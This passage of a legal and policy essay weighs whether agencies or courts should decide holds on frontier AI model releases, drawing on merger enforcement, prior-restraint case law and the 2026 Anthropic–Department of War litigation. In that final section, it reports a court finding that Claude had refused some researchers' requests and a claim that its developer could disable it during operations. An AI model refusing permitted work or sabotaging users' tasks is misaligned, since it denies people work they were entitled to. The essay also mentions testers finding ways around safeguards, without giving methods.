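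A slow procedure therefore needs stronger evidence to be worth using. It also produces better evidence, but only near the end, and the model stays off the market in the meantime. An official with one worrying test result and an estimated 25% chance of harm could justify a delay of 30 days but not 240.

The same official could, however, justify 240 days by ordering 24 holds of ten days each, since each hold needs a p of only 0.09. A ten-day hold averts the damage only if something changes in that time, such as a repeated test or a new safeguard; otherwise it delays the harm by ten days. Whoever rules on an extension should therefore ask what the government expects to learn during it.

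### Comparing the thresholds with the law

Both systems use roughly the same standard for a final merger decision, "more likely than not", which is a fixed threshold of about 0.5. In the example, that threshold is right only for a 100-day hold, where D and H are equal. It would prevent many short holds that are worth their cost and allow some long ones that aren't. If the possible damage is $10 billion, it is too high for every hold in the table.

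Judges are more flexible with temporary orders. *Merger Antitrust Litigation* (Collins, 2026) quotes a 2021 appeals ruling on when to suspend an order during an appeal. The court looked at "the balance of risks of irreparable harm in case of a judicial error", which is the formula in words. The FRONTIER Act's "preliminary determination" could also accommodate a low probability, but the bill doesn't tie the evidence required to the length of the order, so a 45-day order would need no more proof than a five-day one.

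### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula treats a release as a single decision, which is roughly true of open weights. The developer of a hosted model can cut off access when trouble starts, so H covers only the damage done by then. If that were $100 million, a 30-day hold would be justified only if p were above 0.75. For open weights, H covers all the damage anyone might ever do with them, and the threshold falls back to 0.23 or lower. Even that is probably too high, because officials can end a hold at any time but can't recall released weights, and the formula leaves out the value of waiting when they expect to learn something soon.

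Estimating p is harder, because nobody has a record of how often a model with a given test score goes on to help someone attack a power grid. If one expert puts the chance at 5% and another at 40%, they will disagree about a 30-day hold, and no calculation will settle it. The outcome then depends on who has to persuade whom. The model is released if the government has to convince a judge, and held back if the developer has to overturn an official's order.

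The other inputs can be disputed too. The developer knows most about D and has an incentive to exaggerate it. Officials have the opposite bias, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a useful product they kept off the market. H includes deaths, which the sum can count only if someone puts a price on them. I would still want officials to write down their three numbers before signing an order, so that a judge can see which one the case depends on.

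### How often American agencies win

In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals and the two American agencies took 18 enforcement actions, according to the FTC. The agencies sued over five deals and settled five others without a contested suit. Companies abandoned four more and restructured the last four to meet the Justice Department's concerns. The agencies had taken 32 actions the year before.

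The agencies' win rate depends on which cases are included and what counts as a win. The FTC claimed to have won 93.75% of its merger litigation between 2021 and 2025. Quillian and Rutherford (2025), in *Biden-Era M&A Data Shows Continuity, Not Revolution*, found that the FTC had left out three losses, including Microsoft and Tempur Sealy. Adding them lowers its rate to 78.9%, and the rate for both agencies together was 74.1%. They kept the FTC's definition of a win, which includes deals that companies dropped or settled after the agency sued. Their figures imply that the agencies won seven of the 14 cases in which a judge issued an opinion.

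Collins's count is worse for the agencies, at seven wins and 11 losses. He treats a settlement reached during a suit as a loss because he thinks the agency could have had much the same terms without suing. He also argues that the agencies mostly lost ordinary cases for lack of evidence, and that judges may have disliked the Justice Department's refusal to settle. Quillian and Rutherford work for a law firm that advises merging companies, and Collins has represented such companies, but the FTC was hardly neutral in its own count either.

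An agency's loss in court does not prove that the merger was harmless, since the judge may have been wrong. The count better measures how often judges disagree with officials, which was about half the time in cases that reached an opinion. These were the closest cases, because companies tend to give up the ones they expect to lose. Even so, under an agency-prohibition structure, officials would have stopped all 14 deals.

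### Thirty-three prohibitions in Europe

Between September 1990 and May 2025, companies notified the European Commission of 9,647 deals. It prohibited 33, about one in 290. Its 304 in-depth reviews also produced 65 unconditional clearances and 151 clearances with concessions.

The EU courts have annulled at least five of the 33: Airtours, Tetra Laval, Schneider's purchase of Legrand, the merger of the American telephone companies MCI WorldCom and Sprint, and UPS's bid for TNT. This count excludes Three's purchase of O2, where the Court of Justice reversed the annulment, and Illumina's purchase of Grail, where the Commission withdrew its own decision.

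Five out of 33 is about 15%, but this is a poor estimate of how often the Commission was wrong. Many companies never sued, so no judge examined those prohibitions. An annulment may also have little to do with whether the merger was harmful. The Commission lost the MCI WorldCom case because the companies had already withdrawn their deal, and it lost the UPS case because of how it had handled a piece of evidence. The figure also cannot be compared with the American one, because the judges in Luxembourg did not decide the cases afresh.

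### What a late victory was worth

Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, had acquired almost all the shares in its rival Legrand when the Commission prohibited the deal in October 2001. The General Court annulled the prohibition a year later. It found errors in the economic analysis and held that the Commission had not clearly told Schneider about one of its main objections before ruling. The Commission reopened its review and still had doubts, so Schneider went ahead with a sale of Legrand that it had already arranged.

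Schneider then claimed about €1.66 billion in damages. In 2007 the General Court awarded it part of the loss on the sale, but the Court of Justice overturned that award in 2009. The judges held that the decision to sell was Schneider's own, because it had kept the right to cancel the sale if it won its case. Schneider was left with compensation only for the cost of taking part in the reopened review.

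UPS gained less from its court victory. It dropped its €5.16 billion bid for TNT Express, a Dutch delivery company, in early 2013, after warnings that the Commission would veto it. Almost three years later the Commission let FedEx, UPS's American rival, buy TNT without conditions, as Transport Topics' *UPS Loses Compensation Bid in EU* reports. UPS did not win its case until March 2017, when FedEx already owned TNT. It won because the Commission had changed its econometric model, the statistical tool it used to predict prices, without showing UPS the final version.

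UPS sued for €1.74 billion to cover its lost profits, the termination fee it had paid TNT and its costs in the FedEx review. The General Court dismissed the claim in February 2022. According to Ashurst's *UPS loses 174 billion damages claim against European Commission*, the court accepted that withholding the model was a "sufficiently serious breach" of UPS's rights. But UPS couldn't prove that the breach caused its loss, because it couldn't show that the Commission would otherwise have approved the deal.

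Illumina's case depended on whether the Commission could review the deal at all. Grail had no sales in the EU, and its sale to Illumina fell below the filing thresholds of every member state. After a complaint, the Commission invited national authorities to refer the deal to it, and France and five other countries did. The Court of Justice held in September 2024 that national authorities could not refer a deal they had no power to review themselves. It called the thresholds "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024).

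Three days later the Commission withdrew its prohibition, its order to sell Grail and its €432 million fine for closing the deal early, Mondaq reports. Illumina no longer had to pay the fine, but it had already spun Grail off that June and kept only 14.5%. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024) puts Illumina's loss on the investment in the billions of dollars. On 1 April 2026, Grail sued in the EU courts for €33 million plus interest, according to Crofts (2026), *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*, and MLex's *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal*.

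The FTC, through its in-house tribunal, had also ordered Illumina to sell Grail, so Brussels was not solely responsible for that loss. An American appeals court threw out the order in December 2023 because the commissioners had applied the wrong legal standard, but it also found substantial evidence for their conclusion. Illumina decided to sell after that ruling, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU high court hands Illumina consolation prize*. No American or European court ever finally decided whether the merger would have harmed patients.

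A developer that challenged a hold on its model would face the same difficulty as UPS. Even if a court annulled the hold because officials had withheld a test result, the developer would have to prove, to recover its losses, that seeing the result would have enabled it to change their decision. Recovery would be no easier in American courts, whose rules require a private plaintiff to post a bond against losses from a mistaken injunction but exempt the federal government. If Congress wanted the government to pay for wrongful holds, it would have to write that into the law.

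### Undoing a wrong release

The American system is better at correcting the opposite error, because the agency can appeal when a judge wrongly refuses to stop a merger. Collins lists two hospital mergers from 2016, in Illinois and Pennsylvania, in which appeals courts reversed such refusals and the hospitals abandoned their plans to merge. In 2024 a judge in North Carolina refused to stop Novant Health from buying two hospitals, and the companies dropped the deal after the appeals court issued an emergency order.

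Lawsuits over completed mergers can succeed too. Steves & Sons, an American door manufacturer, sued its supplier Jeld-Wen in 2016 over a merger completed four years earlier. A jury awarded Steves $12.2 million for past overcharges, which antitrust law triples, and the judge found that Jeld-Wen should sell the business it had bought. But a ruling can come too late to separate the companies. When the FTC ruled against a merger of hospitals near Chicago in 2007, it made them set up separate teams to negotiate with insurers instead of splitting them up.

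The European Commission has revoked only one of the more than 9,000 merger clearances it has issued since 1990, so Europe almost never corrects a mistaken clearance.

For AI models, the American approach looks safer. Testers and users keep finding new abilities and new ways around safeguards after a model is out, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A permanent clearance would bind the government to whatever it knew on release day. But the power to act later is of little use with open weights, so for those models the government has to rely almost entirely on its decision before release.

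### The pressure to settle

A power to block changes what companies will agree to, even if nobody uses it. Suppose a 30-day hold would cost a developer $300 million. If an official can impose the hold and no judge will review it in time, the developer should accept any condition that costs less than that. If the official has to convince a judge first, and the developer thinks the judge would refuse half the time, it should concede at most $150 million, leaving legal costs aside. In this example, having to win in court halves the government's leverage, whether its demands are good or bad.

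The merger figures are consistent with this. In Europe, the Commission has cleared 512 deals with concessions, more than 15 for each one it has prohibited. In the United States, the pressure on companies varies with the agencies' record in court. After the Justice Department lost a run of cases in 2022, one defence lawyer told Insurance Journal (2022) that "an investigation is inevitable, but an injunction is not", and warned that companies might come to see the department as a paper tiger. Many companies still abandoned their deals. Between mid-2021 and January 2025, the FTC counted 43 abandoned deals among those it was reviewing, 30 of them before it had sued, and the Justice Department counted 26, according to Wachtell Lipton (2025). Judges blocked seven deals in roughly the same period, by Collins's count.

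Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) notes that the agencies under President Trump are more willing to settle. Some of their terms cover more than prices. In June 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, on condition that the merged company would not join with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The FTC says this protects competition between advertising agencies. No judge had to decide whether the merger would have caused the problem, because the FTC approves its own settlements.

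The Justice Department's settlements go before a judge under the Tunney Act. When the department settled its case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper, a rival maker of wireless networks, several states told the court that the terms would not repair the harm the department had alleged. So a settlement can wrongly let a deal through, as well as make unfair demands. Either problem would have been hard to spot in the terms for Fable 5's return, because they were private. If officials had to file such terms with a court, the developer would have a few more pages of paperwork, and the model could stay on the market while the judge read the terms.

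### Who can judge technical or secret evidence

The obvious argument for an agency is that its staff understand the tests, but their expertise is a weaker check when the people at the top can overrule it. Specialists looking at the same file also often disagree. In the Illumina case, the FTC's own administrative law judge heard the evidence and dismissed the complaint, and the commissioners then reversed him. In 2023, after its in-house judges had sided with companies in several big cases, the FTC reduced their rulings to recommendations. Collins thinks it did so partly to protect itself from constitutional challenges and partly to gain more control over the outcome.

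A federal judge may appoint a neutral expert, and could have an outside laboratory rerun a disputed test. Government testers such as those at CAISI could give evidence and answer questions about their methods. The UPS case suggests that access to the evidence matters at least as much as who decides. The Commission had its own economists, but the courts overturned its decision because it had withheld the final version of its economic model from UPS, the party with the best reason to look for mistakes.

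Secret evidence makes that harder. A case for stopping a model might rest on the NSA's classified tests, which an agency can act on without showing them to anyone outside government. The government ordinarily can't win a civil case on evidence that the other side never sees, so in court it would have to declassify the material, find a secure way to share it or do without it. Federal judges can read classified documents in closed session, and in the Guantánamo detention cases they let defence lawyers with security clearances read them too.

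If the secret is a set of prompts that gets a model to write a working attack, the government gains little by hiding the prompts from the developer's cleared staff, because the developer already has the model and needs the prompts to fix it. The danger is in publishing them. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and it could hardly repair a weakness that nobody had described properly.

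A developer can't test intelligence that a foreign service plans to use its model, and sharing that intelligence could expose a source. If it isn't shared, a judge in closed session would be the only outsider able to question it, and would have to do so without the developer's help. Officials are better placed to assess it because they can ask how reliable the source has been. But a judge can still check whether the intelligence is about this model or about AI in general, and whether a narrower order, such as cutting off users in one country, would deal with the threat.

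## What US constitutional law allows

For most products, Congress can constitutionally let either officials or judges decide whether a sale may go ahead. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a company that disagrees with a refusal has to sue. The European Commission has much the same power over mergers. If a frontier model is a product like a medicine, Congress could very likely give an agency the same power over its release.

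Several states and cities once had boards that licensed films before anyone could show them. Because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, the Supreme Court eventually allowed such boards only if they took their objections to a judge quickly. Agency prohibition is therefore on much weaker ground if publishing a model counts as speech.

### Is publishing a model speech?

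The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government controlled encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, but officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before publication. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for appeals within the government and left the courts almost no role.

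The court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. In April 2000 another appeals court decided a similar case brought by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. It agreed that source code is protected speech, but noted that code also makes computers do things. The government could therefore regulate code if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny, meaning that it served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricted no more speech than necessary.

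Model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are further from ordinary speech than source code because nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. The Bernstein majority limited its ruling to source code and did not address compiled software. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Developers can answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, much as Bernstein wanted to publish his program.

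A hosted model raises a different issue because customers receive only its answers. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the law should protect those answers, mostly because users have a right to receive information and to use tools to express themselves. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that the law should not, because no person is communicating through them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, said she was not prepared at that early stage to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether answers or weights are protected speech.

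### What a film censor had to do

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Ronald Freedman, who had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state had convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have licensed the film.

The Court let Maryland keep asking to see films in advance, but held that a censor must, within a brief specified period, either license the film or go to court to stop it. The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Any hold before the ruling may only keep things as they are, for the shortest time a court can manage, and the judge must rule promptly. The justices reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, he may care less about free expression than a court would. They had evidence for this,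 because Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case.

American merger procedure is close to what the Supreme Court required of film censors in Freedman v. Maryland, because the agency has to sue and persuade a judge. A ten-day hold that lapses unless a judge extends it would also meet those requirements, as long as the judge ruled quickly. The European Commission's procedure would not, since Booking had to sue and then waited 33 months for a first judgment. In Freedman, the Court objected to a case in which the exhibitor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one.

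Later rulings give a rough idea of what counts as brief. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before the city went to court. In 1971, in a case about imported photographs, it read time limits into the customs law on obscene material, giving the government 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it. A 30-day waiting period for AI models would fall between the 14 days the Court accepted and the 50 it rejected. If these rules applied to models, the FRONTIER Act's first order would be hard to defend because it can last 45 days with almost no access to a court. Its final order would also be hard to defend because it leaves the developer to sue.

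Even the merger courts would have to speed up, because the 242 days in Henkel were not prompt. If a case were filed at the end of a 30-day wait and the judge took the full 60 days allowed, the ruling would come on day 90, 11 days after the rival in the earlier invented example released a better model. The justices saw a similar problem with films, warning that an exhibitor who won might find "the most propitious opportunity for exhibition past". They suggested letting exhibitors submit films early enough for the courts to finish before opening night. An AI law could offer developers the same choice, but a developer would have to stop changing the model months before launch for the ruling to apply to the released version.

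### The argument that a hold regulates what a model does

A defender of agency power would say that these film cases are irrelevant, because officials who stop a model that can attack power grids do not care what ideas it expresses. The best precedent for this view is *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks, and a group campaigning to legalise marijuana argued that the park district should have to go to court when it refused one. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the park district, because the permit rules dealt with matters such as damage, insurance and double-booking, and applied whatever the message. The Court required only that such rules set standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions.

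Courts have applied similar reasoning to software. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that barred a hackers' magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but held that the order targeted what the program did. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, and accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, a concern unrelated to the content of the videos.

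These precedents help the government, but none involved an official deciding alone whether a publication could appear. A judge issued the DVD order after a trial, and Congress passed the TikTok law. A park permit usually affects when and where people speak, while a hold on a model stops the release altogether.

Which rule applies may depend on the danger. A rule against releasing a model that breaks into a hospital's computers looks like a rule about conduct, because the model itself does the harmful act. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous because of the information it gives people. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated expert advice to terrorist groups as speech and applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny, although it upheld the ban. A single AI statute could therefore face the park rule when officials feared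 a cyberattack and something closer to the film rule when they feared a chemical weapon.

The Court's lead opinion in a 1990 case about licences for sex businesses in Dallas took a middle position. It required quick decisions and quick access to a court, but did not make the city sue or prove its case. Its reasoning was that a business that needs a licence to operate at all has a strong incentive to fight for it in court, unlike an exhibitor with a stake in one film. A developer losing millions of dollars a day looks more like the business, but it may give up like the exhibitor if its model will lose the lead within weeks.

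The government's motive matters too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a president with loosely defined power over models could use it against a company whose chatbot he considers "too woke" or biased. Such an order would target ideas, whatever the legal status of weights. Congress could reduce that risk by naming the technical capabilities that justify a hold, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, and by barring officials from considering a model's opinions. Under such a law, an agency hold on a hosted model would have a reasonable chance in court if the developer could also get a quick ruling. A hold on open weights would have a weaker chance because it would stop publication itself.

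### Two publications the government tried to stop

The New York Times began publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, known as the Pentagon Papers, on 13 June 1971. The government sued to stop it on national security grounds, and on 15 June a judge ordered the newspaper to stop while he considered the case. The government then sued The Washington Post as well. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and later courts have often used those words as the test.

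In New York Times Co. v. United States, the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart voted against an injunction because he could not say that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. An official with one alarming test result could hardly say that releasing an AI model would surely cause such damage. However, several justices in the majority stressed that no statute authorised the government's request, so a law on AI releases would put officials in a better position.

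The government had such a law in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act let the government ask for an injunction against revealing nuclear secrets. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article with a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Morland said he had worked from public sources and interviews. Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

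Warren was in effect using the formula for when a hold is worthwhile, with an enormous H. By that reasoning, a court could stop almost any model that officials linked to a large enough disaster, even if the disaster was very unlikely. But his ruling is weak authority, because no higher court decided the appeal. On 16 September, three days after an appeals court heard the case, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared in the magazine's November issue.

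Both cases followed the court-injunction structure, and in each the government got its first order within about two days of suing. The Progressive case also shows that an order binding one publisher achieves little once someone else has the same information. A hold on one AI model would similarly achieve little once a rival has matched it.

### Agencies that act as judges

Even if the First Amendment leaves Congress free to choose an agency, other parts of the Constitution limit how the agency can work. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 after one of its own administrative judges found that he had misled investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Jarkesy had a right to a jury because the charge closely resembled fraud, which juries have long tried, and the fine was meant to punish.

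An agency could still order a release hold without a jury, because the order is not a fine. The daily penalties in the House bills are more vulnerable to challenge. But *Jarkesy* left in place a 1977 ruling that lets agencies impose fines without a jury for breaking workplace-safety rules, because Congress had created duties that older law did not recognise. A duty to respect a release hold would arguably be just as new. Lying to an agency about a model is much closer to ordinary fraud, so the European Commission's fines for misleading information, which would be especially useful for AI, would be the hardest part of its system for an American agency to copy. The agency would probably have to sue and ask a jury to find that the developer lied.

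A developer could also challenge the agency's procedure in court while the agency's own proceeding was still under way. Companies facing the FTC's in-house tribunal have been able to do this since *Axon v. FTC* (2023), which arose when the FTC challenged the purchase of a smaller camera company by Axon, a maker of Tasers and police body cameras. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Axon could go to court at once, but it did not decide whether the tribunal was unconstitutional. An AI agency with in-house hearings could expect similar suits from its first contested case, although filing one would not lift a hold.

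The Supreme Court then gave the president more control over the people who run such agencies. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, although the law let him remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority treated writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing private companies as executive powers, so the officials who exercise them must answer to the president. On the same day the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

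Congress could still create an AI commission, but it probably couldn't stop the president from dismissing members over decisions he disliked. European commissioners, by contrast, take an oath not to accept instructions from any government, and no national leader can fire them. The House bills are safe from *Slaughter* because they give the power to cabinet secretaries, whom presidents could always dismiss. But for people who distrust a politician with that power, the ruling removes an obvious alternative, a commission independent of the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority vote that includes a member of the other party, though such rules might make an agency slower or unable to act. After *Slaughter*, the strongest argument for giving a judge the final say is probably that federal judges serve for life and a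 president can't remove them.

### Anthropic against the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to two rulings in 2026 on the limits of officials' power to act against an AI company. The dispute began over a contract under which the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so publicly. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

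Anthropic sued in a federal court in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked all three measures. According to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*, she found that the government was probably punishing the company for its criticism and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her order still allowed the department to stop using Claude by lawful means.

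On 27 August Lin made a final ruling, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She held that the measures were unlawful retaliation, that the company should have had notice and a chance to reply first, and that the designation also violated the statute it relied on. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record as "slim". The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that officials had written after announcing two of the three measures. The government's lawyers no longer defended the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. The day after the designation, the memo's author, Emil Michael, had told Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal.

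The department had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to that designation go straight to the D.C. Circuit. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found the department's worry reasonable because Claude had refused some researchers' requests at another agency and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The majority decided that the second statute, unlike the first, does not require a hostile motive, so the two courts did not directly disagree about the designation, but the D.C. Circuit broke with the other court on the Constitution by rejecting Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims.

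On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is on hold until the D.C. Circuit case ends.

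Neither ruling settles much about release holds. The government was acting mainly as a customer, and a customer can refuse to buy a product for reasons that would never justify banning it. Nobody tried to stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. Lin protected Amodei's criticism of the government, and she would have had to protect it whatever his company sold. She expressly left undecided Anthropic's separate argument that the government had discriminated against it because of its views, and she had no reason to consider whether a model or its weights are speech.

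Her due-process ruling is more useful. Under it, the government owes a company it labels a security risk much the same process that the *Ralls* decision required for foreign investment, unless officials can show real urgency. An agency that suspended a model would probably face a similar argument. Officials could claim an emergency on the first day of a hold, but that would be harder by the third week.

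The D.C. Circuit's ruling may matter more, because a developer fighting an order under either House bill would end up in that court. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade group's critical account, quotes the majority as saying that questions involving "assessments of national security" call for "more deference" to the department. If judges deferred as much on AI releases, a developer that had to sue would be at a serious disadvantage. They might defer just as much if the government had to sue first, but officials would have to show them the evidence before a long hold could begin.
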